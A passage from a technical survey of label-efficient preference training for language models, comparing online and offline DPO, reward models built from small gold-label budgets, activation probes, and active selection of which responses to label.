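To test whether better coverage explained the advantage of online training, researchers saved every pair from the online run, shuffled them, and trained an offline policy on the shuffled pairs. This policy performed little better than the original offline policy, except on the Chatbot Arena data. Training on the same pairs in their original order reproduces the online run exactly, so the difference comes from the order of the pairs.

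Better responses didn't close the gap either. When the finished online policy wrote both responses in every pair and the simulated annotator labelled them, offline training on those pairs barely improved on the starting policy. This seems to conflict with the coverage argument, which implies that responses from a nearly optimal policy should be the best ones to label. Tang and colleagues conjecture that the theory fails here because it assumes every response has some chance of appearing, but the finished policy produces only a narrow range of responses. Pairs with one response from the starting policy and one from an early online checkpoint worked much better than pairs from an early and a late checkpoint. Labels seem to help most when the policy would currently write at least one of the responses.

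A policy trained with DPO or IPO implicitly ranks any two responses by how much training has raised the probability of each. In their experiments, offline policies ranked 60% to 70% of the stored pairs correctly, while online policies did slightly worse than chance. Yet the online policies wrote better responses, and ranking accuracy hardly predicted the win rate among offline policies.

The form of the loss helps explain this, because it depends only on the ratio between the changes in the two responses' probabilities. In the blue sky example, the loss is the same whether training doubles the probability of the bouncing balls response and halves that of the wavelengths response, or halves the first and cuts the second to an eighth. In the second case, the policy ranks the pair correctly but has become less likely to give the good answer, and the lost probability has gone to responses without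 labels. Tang and colleagues found that the preferred responses in the stored pairs became less probable during training, most sharply in the offline runs. Online training can correct this because it samples the next pairs from the updated policy, so the responses that gained probability can be labeled.

The evidence partly supported two other explanations, the loss function and the size of the policy. When training imitated only the winning response in each pair, online training still did better on most datasets, but offline training did about as well on Chatbot Arena. With this loss, training on the shuffled online data matched the online run, so coverage was a good explanation for the gap under this loss. Increasing the policy from 770 million to 11 billion parameters narrowed the gap, but slowly.

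Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, tried to explain why some studies found online training essential and others found offline methods sufficient. They compared the main types of methods on toy problems and full-scale language models. In their account, sampling from the current policy and actively lowering the probability of rejected responses both make training mode-seeking. A mode-seeking method can concentrate on a few good responses, whereas imitating a dataset requires keeping every response in it reasonably probable. Tang and colleagues note that the same work found no clear gain from online training when the highest-reward responses already lay within the stored data.

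### An experiment with equal gold labels

*BPO* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2024) has the cleanest comparison. It trained Gemma-2B, a small Google model, on about 10,000 gold labels per task from a simulated annotator, using each label once. The starting policy generated every response in the offline run, while in the on-policy run the current policy generated the responses for each training step. Both runs used the same loss, β and annotator.

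Xu and colleagues made this comparison with three losses (DPO, IPO and SLiC) on summarization, helpfulness and harmlessness. On-policy training did better in all nine comparisons, by 4 to 19 percentage points. So fresh responses helped at equal gold label counts, at least for a small model and a simulated annotator that also judged the final policies.

They then reduced the number of labelling rounds while keeping the total number of labels fixed. They used their own method, BPO, which penalises divergence from the policy that wrote the current batch of responses instead of from the original reference policy. With one round, BPO is the same as offline DPO. The win rates below are against reference responses from the datasets, averaged over three runs.

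| Training | Labelling rounds | Summaries | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 0 | 38.8% | 66.2% |
| Offline DPO | 1 | 72.0% | 82.2% |
| BPO | 2 | 80.2% | 89.1% |
| On-policy DPO | Every step | 77.2% | 90.6% |
| BPO | Every step | 89.5% | 93.5% |

On summaries, a second round of labelling recovered 47% of the gain from labelling at every step, and on helpfulness it recovered 61%. Labelling paused only once, after about 5,000 labels, so that the updated policy could write new responses.

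Part of this gain may have come from the moving reference, which loosens the penalty as it did with REBEL. Two rounds at β = 0.1 can act like a single round at β = 0.05. Xu and colleagues kept β at 0.1 throughout, so we don't know how well offline DPO would have done with a weaker penalty. They did test whether the newer reference helped simply because it was a better model, and found that on-policy DPO with an excellent fixed reference still did worse than BPO. On-policy DPO beat offline DPO by 5 points on summaries and 8 on helpfulness when both used the original reference policy, so a moving reference can't explain that gain.

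These figures are differences in win rate at one label count. Estimating how many additional offline labels would make up the difference requires results at many label counts, such as those in the Google DeepMind comparison of offline, periodic and online training.

### Where stored or mixed responses did as well

Li and Khashabi (2025), in *SIMPLEMIX*, trained two 8-billion-parameter models with DPO on equal numbers of pairs and varied only the source of the responses. The stored responses came from various other models, and the on-policy responses came from the model about to be trained. A large reward model labelled all the pairs. Across both models and two datasets, the length-corrected win rates from stored and on-policy responses differed by less than one percentage point. An equal mixture of the two beat the better single source every time, by 1.5 to 5.9 points.

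This is consistent with Xu and colleagues' result, because Li and Khashabi's on-policy responses all came from the starting model before training, as did Xu and colleagues' offline data. Together, the two studies suggest that online training's advantage comes from generating new responses during training. If a developer can label only one batch, it matters much less whether the responses come from the policy.

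Datasets with the same number of pairs may also require different numbers of judgements. For the on-policy data, Li and Khashabi had the reward model score several responses and kept the best and the worst. With four responses per prompt, as in one of their further tests, finding the best and worst by comparison would take at least four gold labels, even with a perfectly consistent annotator, while a stored pair takes one. The on-policy side therefore had an advantage that would have required more labels, but it only performed about as well as the offline side.

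The averages combine tasks with opposite results. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on-policy data were better by 5.7 points on mathematics prompts and 7.0 on coding, while stored data were better by 2.9 on creative writing and 3.3 on personal recommendations. A plausible reason is that open-ended tasks have many kinds of good response, and other models can supply kinds that the policy rarely produces. But variety alone didn't help. When Li and Khashabi asked the model for deliberately different responses, or sampled more randomly, both the responses and the trained policy got worse.

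*AIR* (2025), a study of how to build preference datasets, compares policies trained on four pairs per prompt, with the same distribution of quality differences in every condition. The best design paired one response from the policy with each of four responses from other models. On average, it scored 1.4 points higher than using only other models' responses and 2.6 points higher than using only the policy's own. The other models' stored responses alone therefore beat on-policy responses alone by about 1.2 points. The success of mixed pairs agrees with Tang and colleagues' finding that one response should be close to the starting policy. The other response can then give the policy something new to learn.

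*CROCO* (Zhang, Basirat and Elliott, 2026) reports a clear need for on-policy data, but its results are less clear-cut. It compares training EuroLLM-9B, a multilingual model, on pairs built from its own responses with training it on pairs built in the same way from a 3-billion-parameter model's responses. When all seven languages were trained together, the model's own responses raised the average benchmark score by about 0.4 points, and the smaller model's responses raised it by about 0.2. The model's own responses gave better results in five languages and worse results in Danish and Italian.

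The ablation also can't separate the source of the responses from their quality, since the other model was smaller and scored much lower on the same benchmarks. The number of pairs was equal, but an off-the-shelf reward model scored 64 candidates to form each pair. Finding the best of 64 by pairwise comparison would take at least 63 gold labels, so the method suits settings where scoring uses no gold labels, rather than those with a small label budget.

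Zhang and colleagues also tried online DPO on Danish. The online policy stayed within 0.2 points of the starting model, while the offline one gained about 0.6. They attribute the gap to the online policy learning to exploit the reward model's biases as it trains against live scores. They call the result only suggestive, because it covers one language and the online run chose from 16 candidates per prompt instead of 64.

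### How stale responses can become

In practice, responses are always slightly out of date by the time the policy trains on them. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measured how much this matters for a Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct policy by changing how often the generating model received the latest weights. Online DPO updated the generating model at every training step, semi-online DPO every 5, 10 or 100 steps, and offline DPO never. An answer checker labelled the mathematics responses and an off-the-shelf reward model labelled the chat responses, so there was no gold label budget to match.

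On a standard set of 500 mathematics problems, offline DPO raised accuracy from 47.4% to 53.7%. Updating every 100 steps gave 58.9%, and updating at every step gave 58.7%. On chat, with GPT-4 as the judge, the length-corrected win rate was 53.2% offline, 81.6% with updates every 10 steps and 83.1% with updates at every step. Semi-online training, which updates only periodically, thus recovered almost all of the gain on both tasks. Similarly, Tang and colleagues found that performance held steady when they shuffled their online data slightly, then fell as they shuffled it more.

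But "semi-online" training still requires many rounds by the standards of human annotation. The chat runs lasted up to 1,500 steps, so updating every 10 steps required up to 150 rounds. Each round covered about 300 prompts, and collecting a gold label each time a prompt was used would take about 47,000 labels. Chat training was too unstable to use with updates every 100 steps, although the same interval worked well for mathematics.

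Staleness is therefore better measured by how far the policy has moved since it wrote the responses than by the number of training steps. That distance depends on the learning rate, the penalty and how often training repeats the same prompts. A developer can measure it without labels, as the KL divergence between the current policy and the one that wrote the batch, and request a new batch when the divergence becomes large. None of these studies establishes a safe threshold.

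### What freshness costs

With human annotators, the main drawback of using more rounds is time, since each round waits for a delivery of labels. Labelling at every step of the summary task took Xu and colleagues 600 rounds, whereas their two-round version would need only two deliveries. They found that more frequent collection generally gave better results, and six rounds would still fit the vendor contract that Lambert describes.

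While annotators work on a batch, the developer can pause training, which leaves hardware idle, or continue training on older labels. Continuing changes the policy, so when the new labels arrive, they are for responses from an earlier version. Smaller batches shorten the wait if annotators are available throughout, but each batch adds checking and coordination work.

Later labels may also be noisier. Guo and colleagues point out that good responses are harder to tell apart than poor ones. If an improving policy writes two responses of nearly equal quality, a label comparing them covers the kind of response the policy now writes but carries little information. When their scores differ by half a point, the Bradley–Terry formula gives the worse response a 38% chance of being chosen. A developer might therefore need to buy more labels in the last round than in the middle ones.

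Generating responses adds little to the cost of human labels, but online training needs hardware that can generate responses during the run. Lanchantin and colleagues used 8 GPUs for generation alongside 32 for training. Updating the generating model less often makes this easier, because the model can produce all the responses needed between updates in parallel.

### When a stored dataset is the better purchase

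Stored labels are worth buying when they come from a much better judge than the developer could afford for new responses. In the summarization experiments by Guo and colleagues, the policy trained on fresh labels from the smallest judge lost to the one trained on stored human labels. A dataset labelled by specialists could similarly be a better purchase than a larger number of fresh labels from a weak LLM judge.

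Existing labels are also a good choice when there is time for only one round. On-policy responses did little or no better in the single-batch comparisons, so a lower price for existing labels is likely to outweigh any advantage. If the developer has to pay for new labels anyway, the results from *AIR* support pairing a response from the policy with a good one from another model.

Stored responses from several capable models suit creative writing and recommendations better than mathematics and coding. For mathematics problems with known answers, an automatic checker can label fresh responses without using the gold budget. The quality of the stored responses is especially important. When Li and Khashabi kept only part of a stored dataset, selecting the pairs with the highest reward scores usually worked better than selecting those to which the policy assigned the highest probability.

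Several models can also train on the same stored dataset, which spreads the labeling cost across them. The labels may be somewhat less useful for a new policy if its outputs are very different from those of the policy they were collected for.

Training on a public dataset uses no gold labels, so a developer can do that first and then use the whole budget to label responses from the resulting policy. This works only if the public labels reflect roughly the same preferences as the gold source. If the public annotators preferred long answers and the gold source prefers short ones, the first gold labels will go towards undoing what the policy learned from the public data.

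## Stretching the labels with a reward model

A policy writes far more responses during training than a developer can afford to have labelled. If each step uses 64 prompts and 16 rollouts per prompt, 1,000 steps produce about a million responses, while the developer may have only 5,000 gold labels. A reward model fitted to those labels can score every rollout, so the labels influence all of training even though no annotator sees the new responses.

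### Where error enters

The developer collects gold labels, fits the reward model to them, uses it to score newly sampled responses, and trains the policy on those scores, with errors entering at every stage.

The labels are noisy to begin with, but this does limited harm, because fitting averages over many labels and independent mistakes partly cancel.

Fitting the reward model adds errors that don't cancel. A few thousand labels are compatible with many scoring functions, and the reward model is only one of them. Suppose annotators liked explanations with everyday analogies, and these explanations also happened to be short. The labels don't distinguish the two properties, so the reward model may give explanations higher scores for being short, and this error will then affect all million scores.

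Sampling makes the scores less reliable as training goes on, because the policy's later rollouts may look quite different from the labelled responses.

Scoring also introduces a selection effect. Many methods train on the best and worst of several rollouts, and a response is more likely to rank first if the reward model overrates it. Suppose the true scores of 16 rollouts and the reward model's errors are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the reward model scores the top-ranked response 2.5 points above the mean, but half of that is error. The response's true score is only 1.25 points above the mean, compared with 1.77 for the response that is actually best.

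Training then magnifies the errors that remain. In the exact solution at β = 0.1, overrating a response by half a point multiplies its probability relative to the others by 148. If training continues long enough, the magnified errors lead to over-optimisation.

A few gold labels on long responses with analogies might show whether annotators like analogies or brevity, but scoring another million rollouts won't, because scoring adds no information about preferences. The reward model still saves labels because it usually starts as a pretrained language model, which can already distinguish analogies from jargon. The labels only have to establish which of these properties annotators like, and training the policy on those preferences then takes compute rather than more labels.

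### A separate reward model or the one inside DPO

DPO also produces a reward model. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) points out that β times the change in a response's log-probability can serve as the response's score, called the implicit reward. An explicit reward model instead computes the score by applying one extra layer to a language model's hidden representation of the response, which is the list of numbers the network uses to encode the text.

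The implicit reward requires no extra training, but it has tended to rank responses less accurately than an explicit reward model. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) compared the two in models of 2 to 7 billion parameters and found that the implicit one was consistently worse. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) found more mixed results in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*. They trained both kinds from the same six language models, with the same loss and the same public dataset of chat preferences, and measured how often each ranked a new pair correctly.

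| Responses in the test | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| Same kind as in training | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |

The explicit model did better on familiar material and when the wording changed, but the implicit one did better by 10 points when the subject changed. In a second experiment, both kinds trained on mathematics problems, and each correctly ranked about 97% of new pairs from the same dataset. On a different set of mathematics pairs, the explicit model scored 98.8% and the implicit one 51.5%. Both were close to chance on chat and code.

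The cause seems to be how a label on one response affects the scores of others. In an explicit model, a training step raises the score of any response whose hidden representation is more similar to the chosen response's than to the rejected one's. These representations encode meaning, so if two explanations of why the sky is blue use the same analogy in different words, their scores should rise together. The implicit reward instead depends on the probabilities of particular tokens. Making "bouncing" more probable at one point in a response makes alternatives such as "ricocheting" less probable there, which can lower the score of an equally good explanation that uses "ricocheting".

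Razin and colleagues found that explicit reward models can generalize to paraphrases far better than implicit ones. Their prompts asked a model whether it agreed with a statement. They wrote four responses expressing agreement, which they labeled as chosen, and four expressing disagreement, which they labeled as rejected. Both kinds of reward model learned to rank these responses perfectly. On paraphrases of the same responses, the explicit models were still perfect, but the implicit models were right only about 2% of the time.

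They also tested whether implicit rewards do worse because the same model has to learn to write good responses as well as judge them. The task was to recognise a route that visits every point in a network once and returns to the start, which is much easier than finding one. The implicit model classified 99.3% of new routes correctly, compared with 98.0% for the explicit model, yet it couldn't produce a single valid route. The difficulty of producing responses may still explain why DPO policies are worse, as Swamy and colleagues argue, but it doesn't explain the difference in ranking.

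These accuracy figures don't show what happens as labels become scarcer, and the best argument about that is theoretical. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) considers a true score that depends on only k of d features. An explicit reward model can use this sparsity, and with the right estimator its error after n labels is of order k · log(d)/n. DPO expresses the score through the policy, which hides the sparsity, so its error is at least of order d/n. If 10 of 1,000 features matter, the explicit model's error is about 14 times smaller, ignoring constants.

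That estimator must limit the number of features it uses, which makes it hard to compute. A more practical one, which penalises large weights, has the weaker guarantee √(k · log(d)/n). With k = 10 and d = 1,000 as before, this guarantee is better than DPO's lower limit only below about 14,500 labels. The provable advantage is therefore greatest for small budgets, though real preferences may not be this sparse.

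Shi and colleagues prove, however, that with unlimited labels DPO does at least as well as the two-stage method if the reward model is too simple to represent the true scores but the policy can represent the best responses. This could well happen in practice, because reward models are often much smaller than the policies they train, with 6 billion parameters against 175 billion in one well-known case. If the policy is the weaker of the two, the two-stage method does at least as well, and collecting new labels online doesn't always let DPO catch up.

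With a few thousand labels on one kind of task, an explicit reward model seems the better choice, because most rollouts will be new wordings of familiar answers. The case for it is weaker if later prompts will be about subjects that the labels don't cover.

### Building the reward model from a small expert budget

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration of the whole procedure on a very small budget in *Cost-Effective Proxy Reward Model Construction with On-Policy and Active Learning*. They trained Llama-2 7B to imitate good answers from about 3,000 seed examples. The resulting policy wrote four responses to each of 16,800 new prompts. A GPT model, acting as the expert, graded 1,700 of these responses from 0 to 5 and explained each grade.

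They then used about 1,500 of the graded responses to train a second copy of Llama-2 to write similar explanations and grades. This evaluator graded the remaining responses. For each prompt, they paired the best and worst of the four responses for DPO, which produced about 15,000 pairs, roughly nine times as many as the expert grades could have supplied.

The gains were small. With responses picked at random for grading, the win rate on a standard chat benchmark rose by 1.18 points from 3.15%, and accuracy on a general knowledge test rose by 1.00 point from 43.11%. Training directly on the expert's grades, without an evaluator, gained less than 0.1 points. Both versions used the same number of expert grades, so this is the relevant comparison for a label budget.

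Grading the policy's own responses also seemed to work better than grading the seed examples. Most of the seed answers were good and received high grades from the expert, so after grading all 3,000, Chen and colleagues had only 200 training examples with an even spread of grades. An evaluator trained on those 200 raised the chat win rate by 0.84 points and the knowledge score by 0.02. But it did better than the random on-policy version on a variant of the knowledge test without worked examples (0.66 points versus 0.10). If the developer already knows roughly how good the seed answers are, 500 grades are enough to build a balanced set, and at budgets around that size, grading seed answers this way was the better option.

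More expert grades made the evaluator more accurate but didn't reliably improve the policy. When the budget rose from 1,200 to 4,800 grades, the gain in chat win rate fell from 1.42 to 0.86 points. Chen and colleagues suggest that noise in a weak evaluator prevents over-optimisation. But the results varied by 0.5 to 0.8 points between runs, so the decline may be due to chance.

Chen and colleagues trained the reward model once, whereas the later periodic and online methods that Asghari and colleagues compare update it as new labels arrive. *GFRIEND* (2025) is part of a line of work on generative reward models that need few examples. These models indicate a preference through the next token they predict, so they need no additional layer. Razin and colleagues found that the advantages of explicit reward models extend to a generative type that scores a response by its probability of answering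 "Yes" when asked whether the response is good.

### Labelling 50,000 pairs with a linear probe

A method from August 2026 uses a much simpler evaluator. Galatolo and Beloucif (2026), in *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, trained a linear probe on the activations of a language model, which are the numbers that its layers compute while processing text. The probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds the results and converts the total into a probability:

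p(h) = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of activations at the last token of a response, and w and b are the numbers the probe learns. The probe needs few labels because the language model stays fixed and already provides most of the representation of the response.

The probe is trained on the language model's activations for the responses in 500 labelled pairs. It learns to give the chosen responses a high probability and the rejected ones a low one. Activations from just past the middle of the network work best, and fitting the probe takes less than a minute on one GPU. The probe then scores both responses in each of up to 50,000 unlabelled pairs, and the one with the higher probability becomes the chosen response. Finally, DPO or a similar method trains the policy on these synthetic labels.

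Galatolo and Beloucif tested models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families on three public preference datasets. The probe agreed with the recorded label on 75% to 80% of pairs in Nectar, 60% to 63% in UltraFeedback and 58% to 62% in HH-RLHF. Galatolo and Beloucif note that human annotators of HH-RLHF agree with each other only about 63% of the time, and treat this as the ceiling on the probe's agreement with the labels. But a predictor can agree with one annotator more often than two annotators agree with each other, because only the annotator's label has to be noisy. If every pair were equally hard, the ceiling would be about 75%. It would be as low as 63% only if annotators either all agreed or split evenly on every pair.

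The alternatives didn't consistently beat the probe. Prompting the small models to judge the pairs themselves gave results close to chance. The 14-billion-parameter model did no better on HH-RLHF, but it comfortably beat the probe on the other two datasets, with 90% on Nectar and 71% on UltraFeedback. Fine-tuning a classifier on the same 500 labels gave about 86% on Nectar, 10 points better than the probe, but worse results elsewhere.

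The paper's headline claim is that the method needs 100 times fewer annotations, which is the ratio of 50,000 labels to 500. That ratio would measure label efficiency only if 500 labels produced as good a policy as 50,000. But with DPO on HH-RLHF, the 14-billion-parameter policy trained on probe labels won 32% of comparisons with the one trained on all 50,000 original labels and lost 66%.

A more useful test kept the probe at 500 original labels and increased the number given to a policy trained directly on them. For the same 14-billion-parameter model, the policy trained with the probe won 47% to 29% against direct training on 500 labels and 47% to 41% against 1,000, but lost 35% to 56% against 2,500. The other models mostly followed the same pattern. So under DPO, using the probe with 500 labels was about as effective as training directly on roughly 1,000 to 2,500, or two to five times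 as many.

### Why IPO seemed to tolerate the errors

The results looked much better with IPO. On HH-RLHF, the 14-billion-parameter IPO policy trained on the probe's labels beat the one trained on all the original labels in 85% of comparisons. About 40% of the probe's labels on this dataset disagree with the original ones, so a method that tolerates label errors should have an advantage.

DPO and IPO respond differently to a wrong label. The DPO loss on a pair keeps falling as the gap between the two log-probability changes grows, so training keeps pushing the two responses apart. DPO also gives the most weight to pairs that the policy ranks against the label, and many of these will be mislabelled. IPO stops widening the gap once it reaches a fixed target, which limits how far a single wrong label can move the policy.

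Label smoothing gives DPO a similar limit. It treats each label as if it had a chance ε of being wrong:

loss = −(1 − ε) · log σ(m) − ε · log σ(−m)

where m is β · h(y⁺) − β · h(y⁻), the margin in the ordinary DPO loss. This loss is lowest at a finite margin, where σ(m) = 1 − ε. In a test with the 0.6-billion-parameter model, raising ε from 0 to 0.4, close to the probe's actual error rate, reduced losses against the policy trained on original labels from 63% to 33%. Most of the change came from ties, which rose from 20% to 43%, while wins rose only from 17% to 25%. Smoothing mainly stopped the wrong labels from doing damage.

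For all five models on Nectar and UltraFeedback, IPO policies trained on probe labels lost more often than they won against IPO policies trained on random labels. This weakens the case for IPO, because a method that learned preferences despite noise should have done better with labels that were right 60% to 80% of the time. The IPO runs may instead have damaged the policy somehow, with more consistent labels doing more damage.

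Four annotators preferred a 3-billion-parameter IPO policy trained on probe labels to the one trained on all the original labels in 76% of comparisons, and also preferred it to the random-label version. The automatic judge ranked the same policy below both, so the human evaluation doesn't resolve the question. With DPO on HH-RLHF, policies trained on probe labels beat their random-label counterparts for all but the smallest of the five models. This suggests that the probe does pass on some of the annotators' preferences, and the DPO results are the safer guide to how much.

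The method may be most valuable where no LLM judge can replace the annotators. PRISM is a preference dataset that records each annotator's background. Galatolo and Beloucif found that the activations of pretrained models separated chosen from rejected responses in PRISM, but that this separation shrank or disappeared in preference-trained versions of the models. They then trained a probe on 500 labels from African annotators aged 18 to 24 and used it to label about 27,000 pairs. In six of eight tests, a policy trained on the probe's labels produced responses closer to the ones the group had chosen than a policy trained on all of the group's own labels did. They measured closeness with a text similarity score, which captures style better than quality.

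### Does a more accurate reward model give a better policy?

Improving a reward model's accuracy may be a poor use of labels if the model is only a means to a better policy. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, September 2026) reports a clear case. Its reward models learned from 60 comparisons of simulated behaviour, such as a robot running, a hand twirling a pen or a ball moving through a maze. The method tracked epistemic uncertainty with a Kalman filter, which updates an estimate after each observation. It applied the filter to a small number of directions in which the network's weights could vary. At each step, it chose the comparison expected to be most informative about the reward model.

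Across 12 tasks, this method predicted new preferences at least as well as four established methods. But when Zhou and Biyik used the reward models to train policies, the policies from all the methods were about equally good.

One reason may be that there was little left to gain, since the policies already matched or did only slightly worse than ones trained on the true reward. The policies also learned entirely from stored behaviour. Zhou and Biyik point out that when such a dataset contains only expert demonstrations, the training algorithm largely ignores the reward and copies the experts. The result shows that better prediction doesn't guarantee a better policy, but it is weaker evidence about a chatbot that is still far from its best.

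Razin and colleagues' language model experiments on reward models as teachers are more informative because they also show which labels help. The researchers trained five reward models on the same prompts but varied the share of prompts whose labelled pair of responses came from the policy. A larger reward model supplied all the labels.

| Share of on-policy pairs | Variance of scores | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on stored responses |
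|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 100% | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |

The reward model trained without any on-policy pairs is the worst at ranking the policy's own responses, but a developer would choose it if they judged these models by accuracy on stored responses, as standard benchmarks do. Its scores for the policy's responses also vary half as much as those of the fully on-policy model, which slows training. Reward models like this trained policies poorly and tended to cause over-optimisation. Using on-policy pairs for three quarters of the prompts gave nearly all the benefit and kept most of the accuracy on stored responses.

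After one pass of training, the variance of the scores had a correlation of 0.83 with the improvement in true reward. Accuracy had a correlation of −0.51 when measured on stored responses and −0.28 when measured on the policy's responses. These negative correlations are not reliable evidence that accuracy hurts, because the comparison covered only a handful of reward models, and one of them was a version of the true reward with deliberately compressed scores, which is perfectly accurate but has low variance. An average of variance and accuracy predicted improvement best, with a correlation of 0.94.

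A reward model's accuracy matters more as training continues. Early on, training on a learned reward model with widely spread scores could improve the policy more than training on the true reward, but the gains levelled off sooner and could reverse. Policies trained with more accurate reward models also reached a given true reward with less divergence from the reference policy.

The best reward model also depends on the policy, as Razin and colleagues found when they trained several policies with four public reward models. The reward model with the lowest benchmark score produced the largest reward variance for every policy, and the reward it assigned rose fastest during training, but it was too inaccurate for the true reward to rise as fast. A developer should therefore test a reward model on responses from the policy it will train, checking both how well it ranks them and how far apart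 it scores them.

### Spending labels where a good policy goes

*Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (Zhang, Chaudhari and da Silva, November 2026) presents SURE, a method that chooses which actions to label according to where the reward model's errors would affect the policy. A developer has a fixed record of an agent's actions and can get numerical rewards for only a few of them. A reward model fills in the rest, and a policy trains on the completed record.

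The paper proves a limit on how far the resulting policy can fall short of the best one:

shortfall ≤ G + (2α / (1 − γ)) · √(average of σ(s, a)² over the best policy's visits)

G is the error due to the limited record, which labels can't reduce. σ(s, a) is the reward model's uncertainty about the reward for taking action a in state s, α sets the width of its confidence interval, and γ is the weight on future rewards. Because the average covers only the situations the best policy would encounter, reducing uncertainty anywhere else doesn't lower the limit.

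Nobody knows in advance where the best policy would go, so SURE estimates this as labels arrive. It trains a policy on the current reward model, finds the situations with the highest estimated value and works out which earlier situations are likely to lead to them. The estimate also includes some weight on the behaviour in the original record, in case the current values are wrong. Each candidate for labelling gets the score

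ρ(s, a) · σ(s, a)² / (1 + σ(s, a)²)

where ρ is the estimated relevance of the situation. A candidate scores highly only if it is both relevant and uncertain.

In a large simulated maze, SURE needed rewards for 0.15% of the recorded states to reach 95% of the performance possible with every reward known. Random selection needed 2.88% and selecting by uncertainty alone needed 2.79%, so uncertainty alone saved almost no labels. On a simulated running task, SURE needed 0.71%, random selection 7.06% and uncertainty alone 2.49%. On each of four tasks, the best alternative needed 1.6 to 4.3 times as many labels as SURE.

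Zhang and colleagues tested only navigation and movement, with numerical rewards instead of preferences, so these ratios don't carry over to language models, though the principle may carry over more easily. For a chatbot answering a single prompt, the situations a good policy visits are the responses it would give. A developer could sample responses from the current policy, keep those the reward model scores fairly highly, and buy labels for the pairs on which several reward models disagree.

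## Running the full online loop: 20,000 labels against 200,000

Asghari and colleagues built a system that chooses which pairs of responses to label while the policy trains. After every 64 labels, the updated policy writes new responses, an ensemble of reward models picks the pairs its members disagree on most, and a simulated annotator labels them. With fewer than 20,000 labels, the policy matched one trained offline on 200,000. The system changes several parts of ordinary RLHF at once, so it is hard to tell where the tenfold saving comes from.

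### The experiment

The policy was a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model that Google had trained to imitate example answers but not yet trained on preferences. The researchers took 202,000 different prompts from an internal Google collection that covers writing, coding, summarising, mathematics, science and other subjects. They used 200,000 for training, 1,000 for choosing settings and 1,000 for the final evaluation.

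The simulated annotator was a reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro. It sampled each winner using the Bradley–Terry probability, so its labels were noisy. Asghari and colleagues used a model much larger than the policy because they wanted the simulated preferences to be more complex than the models learning from them, as human preferences may be. But the simulator follows the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, and every reward model in the experiment assumes that formula. Real annotators are unlikely to fit it so well.

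The researchers compared offline, periodic and online RLHF with a fourth method, information-directed exploration. In the online method, the policy generates 16 responses to a prompt, and the annotator compares two picked at random. The researchers then update the reward model and train the policy on that pair and on a second pair, the highest- and lowest-scoring of the 16. They also train it on the unlabelled prompts, using pairs chosen by score. Information-directed exploration replaces the random pair with the one whose label should be most informative.

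At 20,000 labels, the periodic method hasn't retrained yet, so all its responses come from the starting policy and it is identical to the offline method. The experiment therefore doesn't test how well 20,000 labels would work if a developer collected them in two or six rounds. No run used a batch size between 64 and 25,600, the range that matters most for human annotators.

Shorter intervals would have increased the compute needed to retrain from scratch. Seven intervals of 400 batches already require 11,200 batches of reward model training, four times as many as a single pass over the same labels, and halving the interval would raise that to 7.5 times.

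### The policy update and the affirmative nudge

To update the policy, the researchers take a pair of responses and ask the reward model for the probability p that an annotator would choose Y over Y′. They then change the policy's parameters in the direction

(p − ½ + ε) · ∇ log π(Y | x) − β · ∇ D(anchor, π)

The term ∇ log π(Y | x) is the direction that makes Y more probable, and the bracket in front of it is the reinforcement signal. Without ε, a response with an 80% chance of being chosen gets a signal of +0.3. Swapping the two responses in the same update gives the other response a signal of −0.3.

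D measures how far the policy's token probabilities are from those of the anchor, an older, smoothed version of the policy. After each update, the anchor's parameters become

new anchor = η · old anchor + (1 − η) · current policy

If η were 0.99, the anchor would mostly reflect the last hundred or so updates. Like the moving references in REBEL and BPO, the anchor lets the policy move much further from its starting point over a long training run than a fixed reference would. The offline and periodic methods also use a moving anchor, so it doesn't explain why the online methods did better.

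With ε set to zero, the online policy improved for a while and then collapsed. The researchers could limit the damage by keeping an earlier version of the policy or lowering the learning rate, but both gave worse policies than adding a small positive ε, which they call an affirmative nudge.

Asghari and colleagues support the nudge with training curves rather than a derivation, but it has a plausible explanation. When ε is zero, the two signals for a pair cancel exactly, so both responses can become less probable, as can happen under DPO. When ε is 0.05, the signals in the example become +0.35 and −0.25, which on balance favours the responses the policy wrote and so adds a little imitation of its own output.

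In the textbook version of this algorithm, adding a constant such as the nudge to every signal makes no difference on average, because the pushes towards different responses cancel out. That requires sampling responses from the full policy, but here the policy samples each token from only its five most probable options. On average, the nudge therefore moves probability towards those options and away from the many thousands of tokens that training never samples, which would help to prevent a collapse.

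### An ensemble of 100 reward models

A single reward model gives a score but doesn't show how well the labels support it. Asghari and colleagues use an epistemic neural network, which takes an index number as an extra input and can give a different score for each index. In their version, index 0 gives the main reward model's score, and indices 1 to 100 give the scores of the ensemble members.

All the members share one language model, because training 100 separate ones would take far too much compute. The shared model converts the prompt and response into a list of numbers, and a small network called a head turns that list into a score. The extra heads add less than 5% to the number of parameters. The main head supplies the scores for training the policy, while the other 100 serve only to choose pairs for labelling.

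Each ensemble member adds the outputs of two small networks, one with fixed random weights and one trained on the labels. On the kinds of responses that the labels cover well, the trained network learns to compensate for the random one, so the members give similar scores. On other responses, the random networks keep the members' scores apart. Without the random networks, 100 heads trained on the same labels might give similar scores there only because they had learned to extrapolate in the same way.

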